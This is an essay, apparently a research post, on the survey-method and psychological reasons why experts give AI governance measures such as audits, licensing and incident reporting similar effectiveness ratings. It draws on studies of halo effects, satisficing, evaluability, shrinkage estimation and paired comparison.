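Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic's research project on "intuitive toxicology" covered the effects of dose and exposure, according to slides from the institute Decision Research. The main result, as summarized in the National Cancer Institute presentation, was that many laypeople treated a small exposure as nearly as bad as a large one when a chemical could cause something they dreaded, such as cancer. Toxicologists' judgments of harm depended much more on the dose.

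But toxicologists have feelings about chemicals too. In a later survey of the British Toxicological Society, Slovic and colleagues asked members for a quick good-or-bad rating of various chemicals and for the risk of an exposure less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. The toxicologists tended to judge the chemicals they felt worse about as riskier, even at these trivial doses. Differences in toxicity can't easily explain this, because the survey set each dose relative to the chemical's own level of concern.

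So expertise seems to give some protection, mainly where a field has a firm rule to apply, such as the relation between dose and harm. AI governance has no such rule. Nobody has measured how much risk an audit removes, so experts who want to override their first reaction have little else to base an estimate on.

Familiarity with the thing being rated might also reduce halo effects, but the evidence is weak. *Halo Effects in Marketing Research* cites a 1962 study by Koltuv which concluded that it does, and a 1977 study that didn't find this but had only 14 students.

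### What predicts support for regulating AI

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on general attitudes to AI governance. Its survey covered 3,524 US adults and 425 online master's students who had just finished a course on AI. Respondents said how far they agreed that AI should be used, that it should be "carefully managed", and that the government should regulate it. They also said whether they expected AI to benefit them and society.

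The survey measured four general values: individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk, and scepticism about technology. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues then fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regression equations estimated together. They estimated each value, which cannot be observed directly, from the answers to four questions. They assumed that values and demographic characteristics influence perceived benefits, and that all three influence support for using and governing AI.

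For the US adults, the full model explained about 20% of the variation in support for government regulation. It still explained 19% when the researchers removed the paths from perceived benefits to support, but only 8% when they removed the paths from values instead. People's values therefore added much more to the model's explanatory power than how much good they expected from AI, which added almost nothing.

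Worry about AI also did not fully explain support for regulation. Older and more conservative people saw less benefit in AI and were more hesitant about its use, yet they were less keen on government regulation. This pattern is consistent with people applying their general view of government to AI. However, part of the influence of values on support for regulation may hold almost by definition, because the study describes individualists as people who prefer a smaller role for government.

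The survey measured attitudes but included no question about how much regulation would reduce the probability of any harm, and "benefit" meant the benefit of AI, not of regulating it. An individualist might oppose regulation because they think it wouldn't work, or their opposition might lead them to doubt it. The model can't show which, because it contains no estimate of how well regulation works. The assumption that values come first also rests on theory, since models with other causal directions can fit the same data equally well.

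Values don't influence opinions of every technology in the same way. In the Decision Research slides, 64% of the least egalitarian quarter of respondents agreed that their community should build a new nuclear plant if electricity ran short, compared with 35% of the most egalitarian quarter. But in the survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, egalitarians tended to be more supportive of using AI. A researcher adjusting AI experts' answers for their values therefore couldn't take the size, or even the direction, of the adjustment from studies of nuclear power.

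The master's students' answers provide some evidence that knowledge helps people make distinctions. Across six applications, including medical diagnosis, predictive policing and autonomous weapons, their views on the use and governance of AI varied much more from one application to another than the public's did. The public's answers were still similar across applications when the researchers left out inattentive respondents, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference.

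O'Shaughnessy and colleagues call these students experts, but only about 12% of them worked directly in AI, and most of the rest worked in other computing jobs. There were too few students to fit the full model, so the model's findings about values apply only to the public. The survey also covered one policy across several applications, so it doesn't show whether the students could tell audits from licensing. The answers date from spring 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT's release.

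### Effective, cheap and easy to introduce

If the hazard studies are a guide, experts who approve of a measure will rate it favourably on effectiveness, cost and feasibility alike. But an expert can arrive at many of the same ratings by reasoning. Someone who has watched regulators supervise banks might conclude that regulators are competent and that large companies mostly obey them. That person would expect audits to work, because auditors would find problems and companies would fix them, and to be feasible, because the government could recruit people who know how to do the job. The same beliefs would lead them to rate incident reporting and licensing highly on both counts. A positive correlation between effectiveness and feasibility ratings is therefore weak evidence that feelings shaped either rating.

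Ratings of cost are more informative. People soon stop proposing measures that are expensive and useless, so among the measures that reach a survey, the costlier ones should on average be more effective. Finucane and colleagues made the same argument about dangerous technologies. If experts rate the costlier measures as less effective, it becomes more likely that an overall impression of each measure is shaping both ratings. But an expert might also have a specific reason, such as believing that licensing would drive developers abroad, which would make it both expensive and ineffective.

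An experiment could separate the two accounts better than any correlation. A researcher could describe the same audit, with the same powers and access to models, to two randomly chosen groups of experts, but tell one group that it costs a company $50,000 and the other that it costs $5 million. Because the price doesn't affect what the auditors find, experts who reason about how audits work should give the same effectiveness rating in both groups, or perhaps a higher one for the expensive audit if they take the price as a sign of thoroughness. If their ratings depend on whether they approve of the audit, they should rate the expensive one lower.

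It is better to vary a measure's stated cost and compare the effectiveness ratings than to do the reverse, because in the replication by Efendic and colleagues, information about drawbacks reliably changed ratings of benefits, but information about a lack of benefit did not reliably change ratings of drawbacks. If experts reacted as strongly as those participants did, their ratings would shift by 0.74 to 1.01 points on a ten-point scale, or about 0.3 to 0.45 points on the five-point agreement scale. Many of the practices in the 2023 survey differ from each other by less than that. Experts might react less strongly, and none of the AI surveys described so far ran such an experiment.

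A researcher can also change a fact that affects how well a measure works but gives nobody a reason to like it less. Suppose the catastrophe in the question begins with a developer in a country whose laws require no audits. An expert who had reasoned about American audits should now expect them to help much less, but would approve of audits as much as before. The survey by Uuk and colleagues already allows a rough version of this comparison, because its experts rated each measure against four risks. Approval alone can't explain why they expected safety drills to help much more against sudden harms than against bias.

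## How the questionnaire itself makes answers alike

An expert with no opinion on regulation can still give every measure on a list nearly the same rating. The questions may be too hard to answer properly forty times in a row, and the descriptions may leave out the facts that distinguish the measures.

### Answers that are good enough

Psychologists usually divide answering a survey question into four stages. The respondent works out what the question means, searches memory for relevant facts, combines them into a judgment, and picks the option that best fits it. To rate the statement that third-party audits would be effective, an expert would decide what kind of audit is meant, recall how audits have worked in finance or aviation, estimate how much of that carries over to AI, and choose between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree".

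The survey researcher Jon Krosnick argued in 1991 that many people don't do all this. They satisfice, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for something good enough instead of looking for the best. In weak satisficing, as Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019) explain in *Satisficing in Surveys*, respondents go through all four stages carelessly, and tend to agree with statements or take the first acceptable option. In strong satisficing, they skip at least one stage. A respondent who reads "licensing" and repeats the rating they gave to audits has skipped the memory search and the judgment. Doing this for every item produces straightlining.

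Krosnick expected satisficing to depend on three things:

p(satisficing) = a₁(task difficulty) / (a₂(ability) × a₃(motivation))

The a's are weights. The fraction can exceed 1, so it isn't a true probability, but it leads to a testable prediction. If one respondent has half the motivation of another, making the question harder should raise the fraction twice as much for the less motivated respondent.

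AI experts know and care more about the subject than the general public, so ability and motivation, the two terms in the denominator, are both high. But the task is much harder than most survey questions. Someone asked whether they trust parliament probably has an opinion ready, while a specialist in audits may have one about audits and none about the other 26 measures on the list. Researchers in this field count such ready-made opinions as part of ability, so the specialist might answer one question carefully and satisfice on the rest.

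Roberts and colleagues' review of 141 articles on satisficing shows uneven support for Krosnick's theory. Task difficulty significantly affected the quality of answers in 74% of the articles that examined it. The figures were 68% for motivation and 61% for ability. Of the 64 articles that could have tested whether these factors multiply each other's effects, only half reported that any of them did.

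The theory does worse on straightlining and related patterns. Of 37 articles that examined whether people gave different items the same rating, 15 found an effect in the direction Krosnick predicted and 12 found one in the opposite direction. (An article could count in both groups.) For the tendency to choose options by their position in the list, 22 articles found the predicted effect and 6 found the opposite. Roberts and colleagues add that researchers who find no effect usually conclude that their respondents weren't satisficing, and seldom that the theory is wrong. A row of identical answers in an AI survey is therefore a reason to look more closely at a respondent, but not enough to conclude that they were satisficing.

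### Long lists and neighbouring items

Answers tend to get worse as a questionnaire goes on. Roberts and Eva, in *Data Quality in telephone surveys and the effect of questionnaire length*, analysed an experiment in four European countries with interviews of about 30, 45 or 60 minutes, and found lower-quality answers to later questions. Shortening a long questionnaire doesn't necessarily help. Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025), in *Surely Shorter is Better?*, compared a 50-minute questionnaire with a 35-minute one in Austria and found about the same data quality. Perhaps most of the decline happens in the first 35 minutes. Many experts finish an AI governance survey in much less time than that, so boredom with one repeated scale seems a likelier problem than exhaustion.

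People gave the same answer to about as many statements in a grid as on separate screens when the polling company YouGov compared the two formats. Survey designers often blame the grid, a table with items down the side and the same answer options across the top, for these repeated answers, which are known as straightlining. YouGov asked 5,000 adults to rate six or twelve statements about Christianity and American government, either in a grid or one per screen. With six statements, people gave the same answer to an average of 3.86 of the core items in both formats. With twelve, the averages were 3.79 in the grid and 3.76 on separate screens, so the longer list produced slightly less straightlining.

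YouGov attributes this to more of the added statements being worded in the opposite direction, such as one that religious leaders should stay out of politics. In an analysis it hadn't planned in advance, YouGov found that straightlining varied closely with how many reversed statements people had already seen, which supports this explanation. A reversed statement probably makes a respondent stop and read. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* had no reversed statements among its 50.

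Nosek, Sriram and Umansky (2012), in *Presenting Survey Items One at a Time Compared to All at Once*, also found that showing all the items together did little harm, apart from increasing missing answers. Other experiments have found more straightlining in grids, so the layout may matter for some lists and some people.

There is better evidence that neighbouring items affect how people answer an item. Gehlbach and Barge (2012), in *Anchoring and Adjusting in Questionnaire Responses*, suggest that someone who has just ticked the fourth of five options starts the next, similar item by considering whether the fourth option fits again. They tick it if it seems close enough, and otherwise move along the scale only until they reach an option that does.

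In the first of Gehlbach and Barge's three experiments, 172 teachers and trainee teachers answered 50 questions about multicultural teaching. One version of the questionnaire placed 20 pairs of similar questions side by side, and the other separated them. Across the experiments, similar items correlated more strongly when they were adjacent, which could inflate Cronbach's alpha. The results didn't consistently fit the explanation that staying on one topic helps people remember more about it and so answer more consistently. If that were the cause, correlations should rise among all the items in a block, not just between immediate neighbours.

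Surveys of AI governance measures often list similar measures together. If experts' ratings of audits, independent evaluations and red teaming are correlated, this may be because experts regard them as one kind of measure, or because the questionnaire listed them in a row.

### Agreeing, running out of scale, and rounding

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Suppose that 15% of a panel agree with everything, and that of the others, 80% believe audits would work and 40% believe content labels would. The survey will show 83% agreement for audits and 49% for labels. Both figures are too high, and the gap between them has shrunk from 40 points to 34.

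Experts who agree with every statement can't account for much of the agreement that Uuk and colleagues found. Only 16% of the experts agreed that unlearning would protect democracy, so at most 16% can have agreed with everything. Even if 16% did, 89% of the others must have agreed that incident reporting would work against CBRN harms. This calculation doesn't count people who agree only when they are unsure, who may be more common among experts.

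A survey can instead ask how effective a measure would be, with answers from "not at all effective" to "extremely effective". Saris, Revilla and colleagues randomly assigned people in representative samples to questions of this kind or to agree-disagree questions. They also asked about several topics in several formats, which let them separate people's opinions from the effects of the format. The agree-disagree answers were of much lower quality.

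A coarse scale makes answers alike even when respondents think carefully and have no urge to agree. An expert might "strongly agree" that a measure is effective if it cuts the risk by more than 10%, so a measure that cuts it by 12% and one that cuts it by 60% get the same answer. Most ratings in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* fell on the top two points of the scale, and anyone who used only those two points must have given at least 25 of the 50 practices the same rating.

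Probability questions offer many more possible answers, but people don't use most of them. In the nuclear study by Williams and colleagues, five of the experts' six median cuts were multiples of five, which suggests a good deal of rounding. An expert who rounds to the nearest ten would report 20% both for a policy they put at 16% and for one they put at 24%, although the second cut is 50% larger. Rounding could explain why the experts, unlike the superforecasters, rated failsafe reviews and the AI policy equally.

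Some survey researchers treat rounding as a sign of low effort. It can also be honest, because nobody can estimate as precisely as an answer of 17% suggests. In both cases, rounding can hide differences between the measures.

### Two dictionaries

Respondents who make an effort still need something to judge a measure against. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were music majors shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both were willing to pay more for the one with 20,000 entries. Among students who saw only one, those who saw the intact dictionary offered more. That difference was not statistically significant on its own, but the reversal between the two conditions was.

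Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Students who see only one dictionary therefore price it mainly by its cover. When they see both, they can judge the number of entries by comparison, and they put a higher price on the dictionary with twice as many.

In a second experiment, students set salaries for two programmers. One had better grades, but the other had written 70 programs in a certain language, compared with the first's 10. Students who saw only one of them offered an average of $32,700 to the programmer with better grades and $26,800 to the one with more experience. Students who saw both offered $31,200 to the one with better grades and $33,200 to the one with more experience. Hsee also asked the students who saw one candidate how well they could judge each quality, on a scale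 from 1 to 4. The average was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for the number of programs.

Something similar could happen with AI audits. One scheme might inspect 10 models a year and publish its reports, while another inspects 50 and keeps its reports secret. Experts who rated each scheme alone would probably judge it by whether its reports were public, because most people can't say whether 10 or 50 inspections is enough. An expert who saw both schemes would at least notice the fivefold difference in inspections.

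In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) explain why people give similar ratings to hard-to-judge values when they see them separately. For example, evaluators who know nothing about a business school entrance test will on average rate an applicant who scored 590 and one who scored 610 both as neutral. If they know only that the average applicant scores 500, they will rate both as good. They can judge the scores properly only if they also know the highest and lowest realistic scores.

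Most experts who rate AI measures know that a measure with no effect is worthless, and they think most measures on the list do something. But nobody can tell them what a very good measure achieves. Such an expert could rate almost the whole list as "effective" even if they answered carefully and had no general liking for regulation.

### The part and the whole

In experiments by Hsee (1998), people valued a dinnerware set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones, but only when they saw one set at a time. A licensing bill rated on its own might likewise score lower if its drafters added several useful provisions and one bad one.

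The dinnerware result is an extreme case of insensitivity to scope, in which people's valuations respond too little to how much of something they get. In a well-known 1992 study, Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch asked separate groups of Vancouver residents what they would pay for better environmental services, better preparation for disasters, or better rescue equipment and trained staff. The environmental services included the disaster preparation, which included the equipment and staff, yet the groups offered broadly similar amounts. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were buying the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, and that part of a cause gives nearly as much satisfaction as all of it.

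Critics objected that the descriptions were too vague to support this conclusion. A resident who heard only about rescue equipment didn't know how much of it the money would buy, and may have assumed that the rest of the preparations would come with it. A resident who assumed this was valuing a larger package than the researchers had in mind, not ignoring scope. Defenders of these surveys also argue that people offer more money for larger quantities when the questions describe the quantities clearly.

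When experts give "third-party audits" and "incident reporting" the same score, they may not have noticed that one would prevent more harm than the other. Or they may have pictured a government that runs audits, incident reporting and much else, and rated all of its measures together both times.

The nuclear experts responded to scope to some extent, since their median cut was larger for all six policies together than for any one of them. However, they judged the single policies and the whole set in the same study, and a larger package is easier to recognise alongside smaller ones.

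### Perfect audits and perfect licences

When a questionnaire describes measures briefly, respondents have to fill in the details, and experts might imagine the version of each measure that works best. A strict audit probably has more in common with a strict licence than with a token audit, so experts who imagine strict versions of both would rate them similarly.

An instruction to assume good enforcement, like the one Uuk and colleagues gave, makes experts deliberately ignore how well each measure would work in practice. Suppose an expert thinks audits, incident reporting and licensing would each cut the risk by 30% if everything went well. The expert also thinks that in practice audits would achieve 80% of this, because companies already employ auditors. Incident reporting would achieve 50%, because companies would hide some incidents, and licensing 20%, because the agency would never get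 enough staff. The expert therefore expects cuts of 24%, 15% and 6%, but answers 30% for all three measures because of the instruction.

The instruction to ignore the chance of proper enforcement can also make measures look more different than they would be in practice. A measure that could remove 60% of the risk but would achieve only a third of that would remove 20%, the same as one that could remove 25% and would achieve four fifths of it. Keeping politics out of the answers is a reasonable aim, but for many measures the chance of proper enforcement may be what experts know most about.

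### Five criteria at once

The questionnaire can also make ratings more alike by asking for them all together. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, Ito and Kashima (2024) paid workers on a crowdsourcing site to rate 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles for job applications on coherence, organization, writing style, readability and overall quality. In some tasks the workers rated a text on a single criterion, and in others on all five at once.

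| | One criterion at a time | All five at once |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews: variance between criteria | 0.538 | 0.338 |
| Reviews: average rating | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| Profiles: variance between criteria | 0.558 | 0.404 |
| Profiles: average rating | 3.43 | 3.45 |

When workers rated everything together, the variance of a worker's ratings of a single text across the criteria fell by 37% for reviews and 28% for profiles. The average ratings barely moved, so anyone who looked only at the averages would have missed the change.

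Ito and Kashima attribute the fall to a halo effect, but their experiment can't establish how much of it a halo caused. They didn't assign workers to the two conditions at random, and many workers took part in both. The paper also contradicts itself about which condition came first, so practice or boredom may have played a part. Workers who rated one criterion at a time did so on different days, and any change in their mood or standards between days would have made their ratings more varied, even if they saw nothing more in the text. Workers also earned ten cents for five separate ratings but five cents for five ratings made together.

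Another of their results suggests that a halo wasn't the whole cause. When workers rated everything together, their ratings of *different* texts on the same criterion also became more alike. The variance fell by 21% for reviews and 11% for profiles. An overall impression of each text would make the ratings within a text similar, but it wouldn't bring the ratings of good and bad texts closer together. Workers in this condition used the ends of the scale less, which would make ratings more alike both within a text and across texts.

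The experiment is most relevant to surveys that ask about a measure's effectiveness, cost and feasibility in one row. An expert's answers in such a row may differ less than if the expert had considered each quality separately. The experiment is weaker evidence about a grid that lists many measures and asks only about effectiveness, because the workers rated several qualities of a single thing.

That distinction helps to explain why seeing things together sharpened judgments in Hsee's experiments but made them more alike here. Students learned from the second dictionary that 10,000 entries isn't many. A worker learns nothing about spelling from a rating for coherence, but can easily reuse that rating in the next box. The number of comparisons matters too. Hsee's students had one to make, whereas a grid of 27 measures contains 351 pairs. An expert is unlikely to go through them all, and may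 compare each measure only with the one above it.

Showing one measure per screen doesn't fully prevent comparison. Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as ends of a continuum, because someone who judges options one after another can remember the earlier ones. An expert who has just rated audits still has them in mind when licensing appears on the next screen. The expert can compare the two in substance if the descriptions state how many models each measure would cover and what powers it would give the authorities. If the descriptions give only names, the easiest thing to carry over to the next screen is the previous rating.

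## When similar ratings may be correct

Experts who think carefully can also give nearly equal estimates. The measures may be about equally effective, or nobody may know enough to say which are better. At least five lines of reasoning lead to similar ratings, and a survey could test predictions that follow from each.

### Finding the same dangers

Many governance measures reduce risk in much the same way. Among the 27 measures in the survey by Uuk and colleagues, risk assessments before deployment include tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits give outsiders access to test the model, and external assessments check how well the company ran its own tests. All three work by finding dangers before release. Suppose 40% of the risk comes from dangers that tests could reveal in time. Then no measure of this kind can cut the risk by more than 40%, and if each one finds about half of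 those dangers, the correct rating for each is about 20%.

Two measures can also prevent the same harm by removing different conditions that it requires. Suzuki (2025), in *Unraveling Causality*, describes the sufficient cause model, in which a set of conditions together brings about an outcome. Suppose that an AI-assisted epidemic requires both a model that gives dangerous instructions and a company that sells DNA without checking the order. Perfect safeguards on the model would prevent it, and so would perfect screening of orders, so a rating of 100% is correct for each. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, points out that, for the same reason, the shares of a disease that researchers attribute to single risk factors usually add up to more than 100%. For example, one heart attack can count towards both high blood pressure and high cholesterol.

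If overlap explains similar ratings, measures that work in the same way should get similar ratings and other measures should not. The survey by Uuk and colleagues only partly fits this pattern. Between 62% and 87% of experts agreed that audits, risk assessments and external assessments would be effective, depending on the measure and the risk. But whistleblower protections and incident reporting, which don't depend on tests before release, got similar levels of agreement.

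These measures arguably uncover dangers too. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review that the UK government commissioned, highlights threat modelling to find vulnerabilities, capability evaluations to assess dangerous behaviour, and incident reporting to gather more evidence. But if all of this counts as "uncovering dangers", overlap could explain almost any set of similar ratings.

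A better test is to ask what a measure would add once another is in place. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, ask this about risk factors for stroke. Better diets prevent some strokes that treating high blood pressure would also have prevented, and they lower some people's blood pressure, so later treatment prevents fewer strokes. Similarly, experts who think audits and company tests find the same dangers should expect audits to add much less if companies already test well. Experts who simply approve of audits have no reason to lower their rating.

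Equal ratings can hide how little protection a set of measures adds. Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten AI safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques all fail under the same conditions, it is still 10%. Measures that rely on pre-release tests share at least one weakness, because these tests don't always predict how a model behaves in the real world (CADE, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*).

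### A list without the weak candidates

If researchers screened out weak proposals before the survey, the remaining measures should get high and similar ratings. Researchers can test this by putting a few of the rejected proposals back on the list, where the same respondents should rate them lower.

The screening narrows the real differences more when recommendations track effectiveness more closely. Suppose researchers keep the most strongly recommended third of proposals, and both recommendations and true effects follow a normal distribution. If the two correlate perfectly, the standard deviation of the true effects falls by about 47%. If their correlation is 0.3, it falls by only about 3%.

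Screening by reputation therefore selects measures with similar reputations, but not necessarily similar effects. Respondents who share the screeners' general opinions will like nearly all of these measures, even if some work much better than others.

### Estimates from little evidence

An expert who knows little about any single measure should keep the estimates close together. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, explain the statistical reason with data on schools in North Carolina. When a school appears to raise its students' test scores unusually well or badly, part of that result is often luck. The best guess is therefore somewhere between the school's own result and the average for all schools:

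best estimate = λ × own estimate + (1 − λ) × average

λ = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of errors)

Suppose an expert believes that governance measures cut the risk by 20% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across measures. Considering each measure separately, the expert estimates 40% for audits, 20% for incident reporting and 5% for licensing, but knows that the errors in such estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points. Then λ, the weight on the separate estimate, is 25/(25 + 225), or 0.1, and the best estimate for audits is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 20 = 22%. If the errors had a standard deviation of 5 points, λ would be 0.5.

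| Measure | Expert's own reasoning | Best estimate, weak evidence (λ = 0.1) | Best estimate, better evidence (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 40% | 22% | 30% |
| Incident reporting | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Licensing | 5% | 18.5% | 12.5% |

With weak evidence, a 35-point range shrinks to 3.5 points. An expert who also rounds to the nearest five will answer 20% for all three measures.

The evidence on AI measures seems weak. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the evidence on real-world effectiveness as limited. Experiments on changing people's behaviour are much easier, yet *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) says surprisingly little is known about which approaches work best in a given policy context. Hull and Kolesár have test scores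 from thousands of students, and their average λ is 0.81 for elementary schools and 0.94 for middle schools.

Similar estimates of this kind don't show that the measures are equally good. In the example, the true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, but the best estimates would have a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points. Shrinkage also works badly for true outliers, which are the measures a policymaker would most like to find. It improves accuracy only for measures within about 3.3 standard deviations of the average (√(2 + 225/25), by Hull and Kolesár's formula). A measure that really cut the risk by 40% would be outside that range.

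Experts who reason this way should report a lot of uncertainty and respond to good evidence. If a study estimated a 40% cut from audits, with a standard error of 3 points, the expert in the example should raise the estimate for audits from 22% to about 35% and change the other estimates much less. A researcher could test this by describing such a study as a hypothetical and asking respondents for new estimates. Audit specialists should also depart further from the average when rating audits than when rating measures they know less about.

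Hull and Kolesár can calculate the average from measured schools, but no comparable measurements exist for AI catastrophes. An expert's average of 20% may therefore reflect little more than their general attitude to regulation, yet with a λ of 0.1 it gets 90% of the weight in every estimate. Weak evidence can justify keeping the estimates close together, but not the choice of 20% over 2% or 60% as the average.

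### One belief behind every estimate

Some beliefs should affect an expert's ratings of nearly every measure. Suppose two experts agree that audits would cut the risk by 40%, incident reporting by 30% and licensing by 50% if governments enforced the rules. One thinks there is an 80% chance of proper enforcement, and the other thinks there is a 20% chance. If unenforced rules achieve nothing, the first expert should answer 32%, 24% and 40%, and the second should answer 8%, 6% and 10%. The two experts disagree only about enforcement, but their answers make it look as if they disagree about regulation in general and as if the second sees little difference between the measures.

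Beliefs about how hard it is to make AI safe can have the same effect. Dung and Mai discuss the "safety tax", which is what developers have to give up to make a system safe, often some of its performance. If developers won't accept that loss, many safety techniques fail at once. For example, the world could avoid catastrophe by building only AI as weak as that of 2010, but developers have far too much to gain from stronger systems. An expert who thinks that safe systems will always be much less useful should expect less from any measure that leaves the choice to developers.

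To test this explanation, a researcher can ask respondents to assume that governments enforce the rules. Both experts in the example should then answer 40%, 30% and 50%. If their answers still differ, something other than their views on enforcement is causing the difference. Uuk and colleagues gave all their respondents an instruction like this. A survey that gave it to a random half could show how much of the variation comes from views on enforcement. Doubts about government inspectors also should not lower estimates for some measures, such as security that a company adopts to stop thieves from stealing its models.

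Respondents' dislike of regulation may lead them to believe that governments enforce rules badly. The test can show that this belief explains their ratings, but not why they hold it.

### Measures that need each other

Some measures achieve little alone. An audit may find that a model is dangerous, but without licensing nobody has the power to stop its release. A licensing authority without audits has that power but doesn't know which models to stop. Suppose that the probability of catastrophe is as follows:

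| | Without licensing | With licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Without audits | 10% | 9.5% |
| With audits | 9.5% | 5% |

Each measure alone cuts the risk by 5%, and the two together cut it by 50%. An expert who assumes no licensing should therefore rate audits at 5%. An expert who assumes licensing is already in force should rate them at 47%, because they lower the risk from 9.5% to 5%. An expert who assumes an even chance of licensing should rate them at about 26%, because they lower the expected risk from 9.75% to 7.25%. These experts agree on every number in the table and differ only in how likely they think licensing is.

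The same calculations apply to licensing, so an expert who assumes an even chance that the other measure will be introduced should rate both at 26%. If a policymaker took these equal ratings to mean that either measure would be enough, and introduced only the cheaper one, the risk would fall by just 5%.

The ratings are equal partly because the example is symmetrical, but complementary measures tend to have similar ratings even without that symmetry. Let *a* be the number of points by which audits alone lower the risk, *b* the number for licensing alone and *c* the number for both. Audits add *c* − *b* when licensing is already in force, and licensing adds *c* − *a* when audits are. These contributions differ by *a* − *b*, so if both measures do almost nothing alone, each must add almost the same amount to the other.

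There is also no single correct way to divide the credit. If audits come first, they get 0.5 of the 5 points and licensing gets 4.5. If licensing comes first, the shares are swapped. Ferguson and colleagues average each measure's contribution over all possible orders, which gives each measure 2.5 points here. This shares the total fairly, but it doesn't predict what will happen if a government adopts only one of the measures. Levine agrees with the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who argued earlier that it is meaningless to divide causation between factors that act together.

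The survey by Uuk and colleagues contains at least one pair of this kind. It describes a ban on high-stakes uses as requiring "know-your-customer" checks on who is using a model, and it also lists such checks as a separate measure. Respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, but that assumption leaves open whether the other 26 are in force at the same time.

It is uncertain how often measures reinforce each other in practice. The best-studied comparison is personnel policy. *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity* used data from 26 steel plants and found that practices such as teamwork, training and incentive pay raised productivity more in combination than in isolation. But *Human Resource Management in India* (Singh, Wood and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 252 personnel directors and found that sets of mutually supporting practices did not do disproportionately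 better than a few focused ones. *A Systematic Review of Human Resource Management Systems and Their Measurement* (Boon, Den Hartog and Lepak, 2019) also treats the extent of such synergy as unsettled. An expert who claims that two AI measures need each other should therefore be able to explain why.

A researcher can test for complementarity by asking for all four numbers in the table. Respondents who see audits and licensing as complements should expect much more from the pair than their separate estimates imply, but should not expect the same of audits and content labels. Respondents seem able to consider how policies combine. In the nuclear study, a few experts thought that Williams and colleagues' six policies would raise the risk if countries adopted them all, because so much change would be destabilizing.

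### What would change their answers

Written reasons help to show whether similar ratings are justified, but people can think of a sensible reason after choosing a number. A reason is better evidence if it implies how the respondent should answer other questions. For example, a respondent who says that audits and risk assessments both depend on tests before release should lower both ratings if told that the tests miss most dangers. Their rating for whistleblower protections should fall less, because employees may know about dangers that the tests missed.

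Changing one detail of a survey question can help show why experts gave similar ratings. Suppose four experts each rate audits at 20%, and a researcher then tells them that licensing is already in force. An expert who thinks the two measures stop the same dangers should lower the rating for audits, and one who thinks each depends on the other should raise it. An expert who chose 20% for lack of evidence would hardly change it, nor would one who just likes regulation. To tell those last two apart, the researcher has to offer evidence about audits and see whether only the rating for audits changes.

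Williams and colleagues also varied a detail in their study of AI-enabled epidemics. AI let 10% of non-experts make influenza virus in one version and 50% in the other. Experts expected the two safeguards to bring the risk back close to the baseline in both versions, which makes sense if the safeguards mainly block the danger that AI adds. If experts had taken a fixed percentage off any risk, more would have remained in the more dangerous version. But "close to the baseline" only roughly describes group medians, so this is weak evidence about how individuals reasoned.

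A measure's ratings should also differ between risks it can reduce and those it can't. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, agreement that filtering a model's inputs and outputs would be effective ranged from 51% to 84% depending on the risk. A general liking for filters can't explain that variation. Some participants wanted more specific scenarios, such as a government using AI to develop a new pathogen, which would have tested this more precisely.

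Comments from a few respondents are a poor guide to why the whole panel rated measures as it did. Only 24 of the 76 experts commented on feasibility, and they warned that audits may struggle to detect bias. Yet at least 62% of the panel agreed that audits would be effective against each of the four risks, including bias.

An expert can know very little about how well a measure works and still know what it can't do. Experts don't need a trial to know that labels on AI-generated pictures don't stop anyone from stealing a model. If an expert says that labels and better information security would each cut the risk from stolen models by 20%, a lack of evidence doesn't justify that answer.

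## Pairwise comparison, best-worst choice and forced ranking

An expert who rates audits and licensing at 20% each may think they are equally good, or may never have compared them. A researcher can force a comparison by asking which of the two would reduce the risk more. The expert then can't rate both the same, or rate both higher because they favor regulation in general. With enough of these choices, the researcher can place every measure on one scale. But the expert has to choose even when they see no difference, so the researcher has to interpret the scale carefully.

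### From choices to distances

The method goes back to *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, a 1927 study of crime by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. He gave 266 students all 171 possible pairs of 19 offences and asked them to underline the offence in each pair that they thought more serious. If the two seemed equally serious, they had to guess.

Suppose 90% of students call offence A worse than B, and 55% call B worse than C. The gap in seriousness is then presumably larger between A and B than between B and C. To measure the gaps, Thurstone assumed that the apparent seriousness of an offence varies from one judgment to the next, following a normal curve around an average. On that curve, 90% corresponds to 1.28 standard deviations and 55% to 0.13, so the gap between A and B is about ten times as large as the gap between B and C. He summed each offence's distances from all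 the others to get its score, and set the least serious offence, vagrancy, at zero.

The scores predicted the students' choices quite well. For example, they implied that 83% would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did. But the scores put the two most serious offences in the wrong order. In the direct comparison, 56% of students called homicide worse than rape, yet rape got the higher score because of how it fared against the other 17 offences. Thurstone thought the reversal might just be due to unreliable data.

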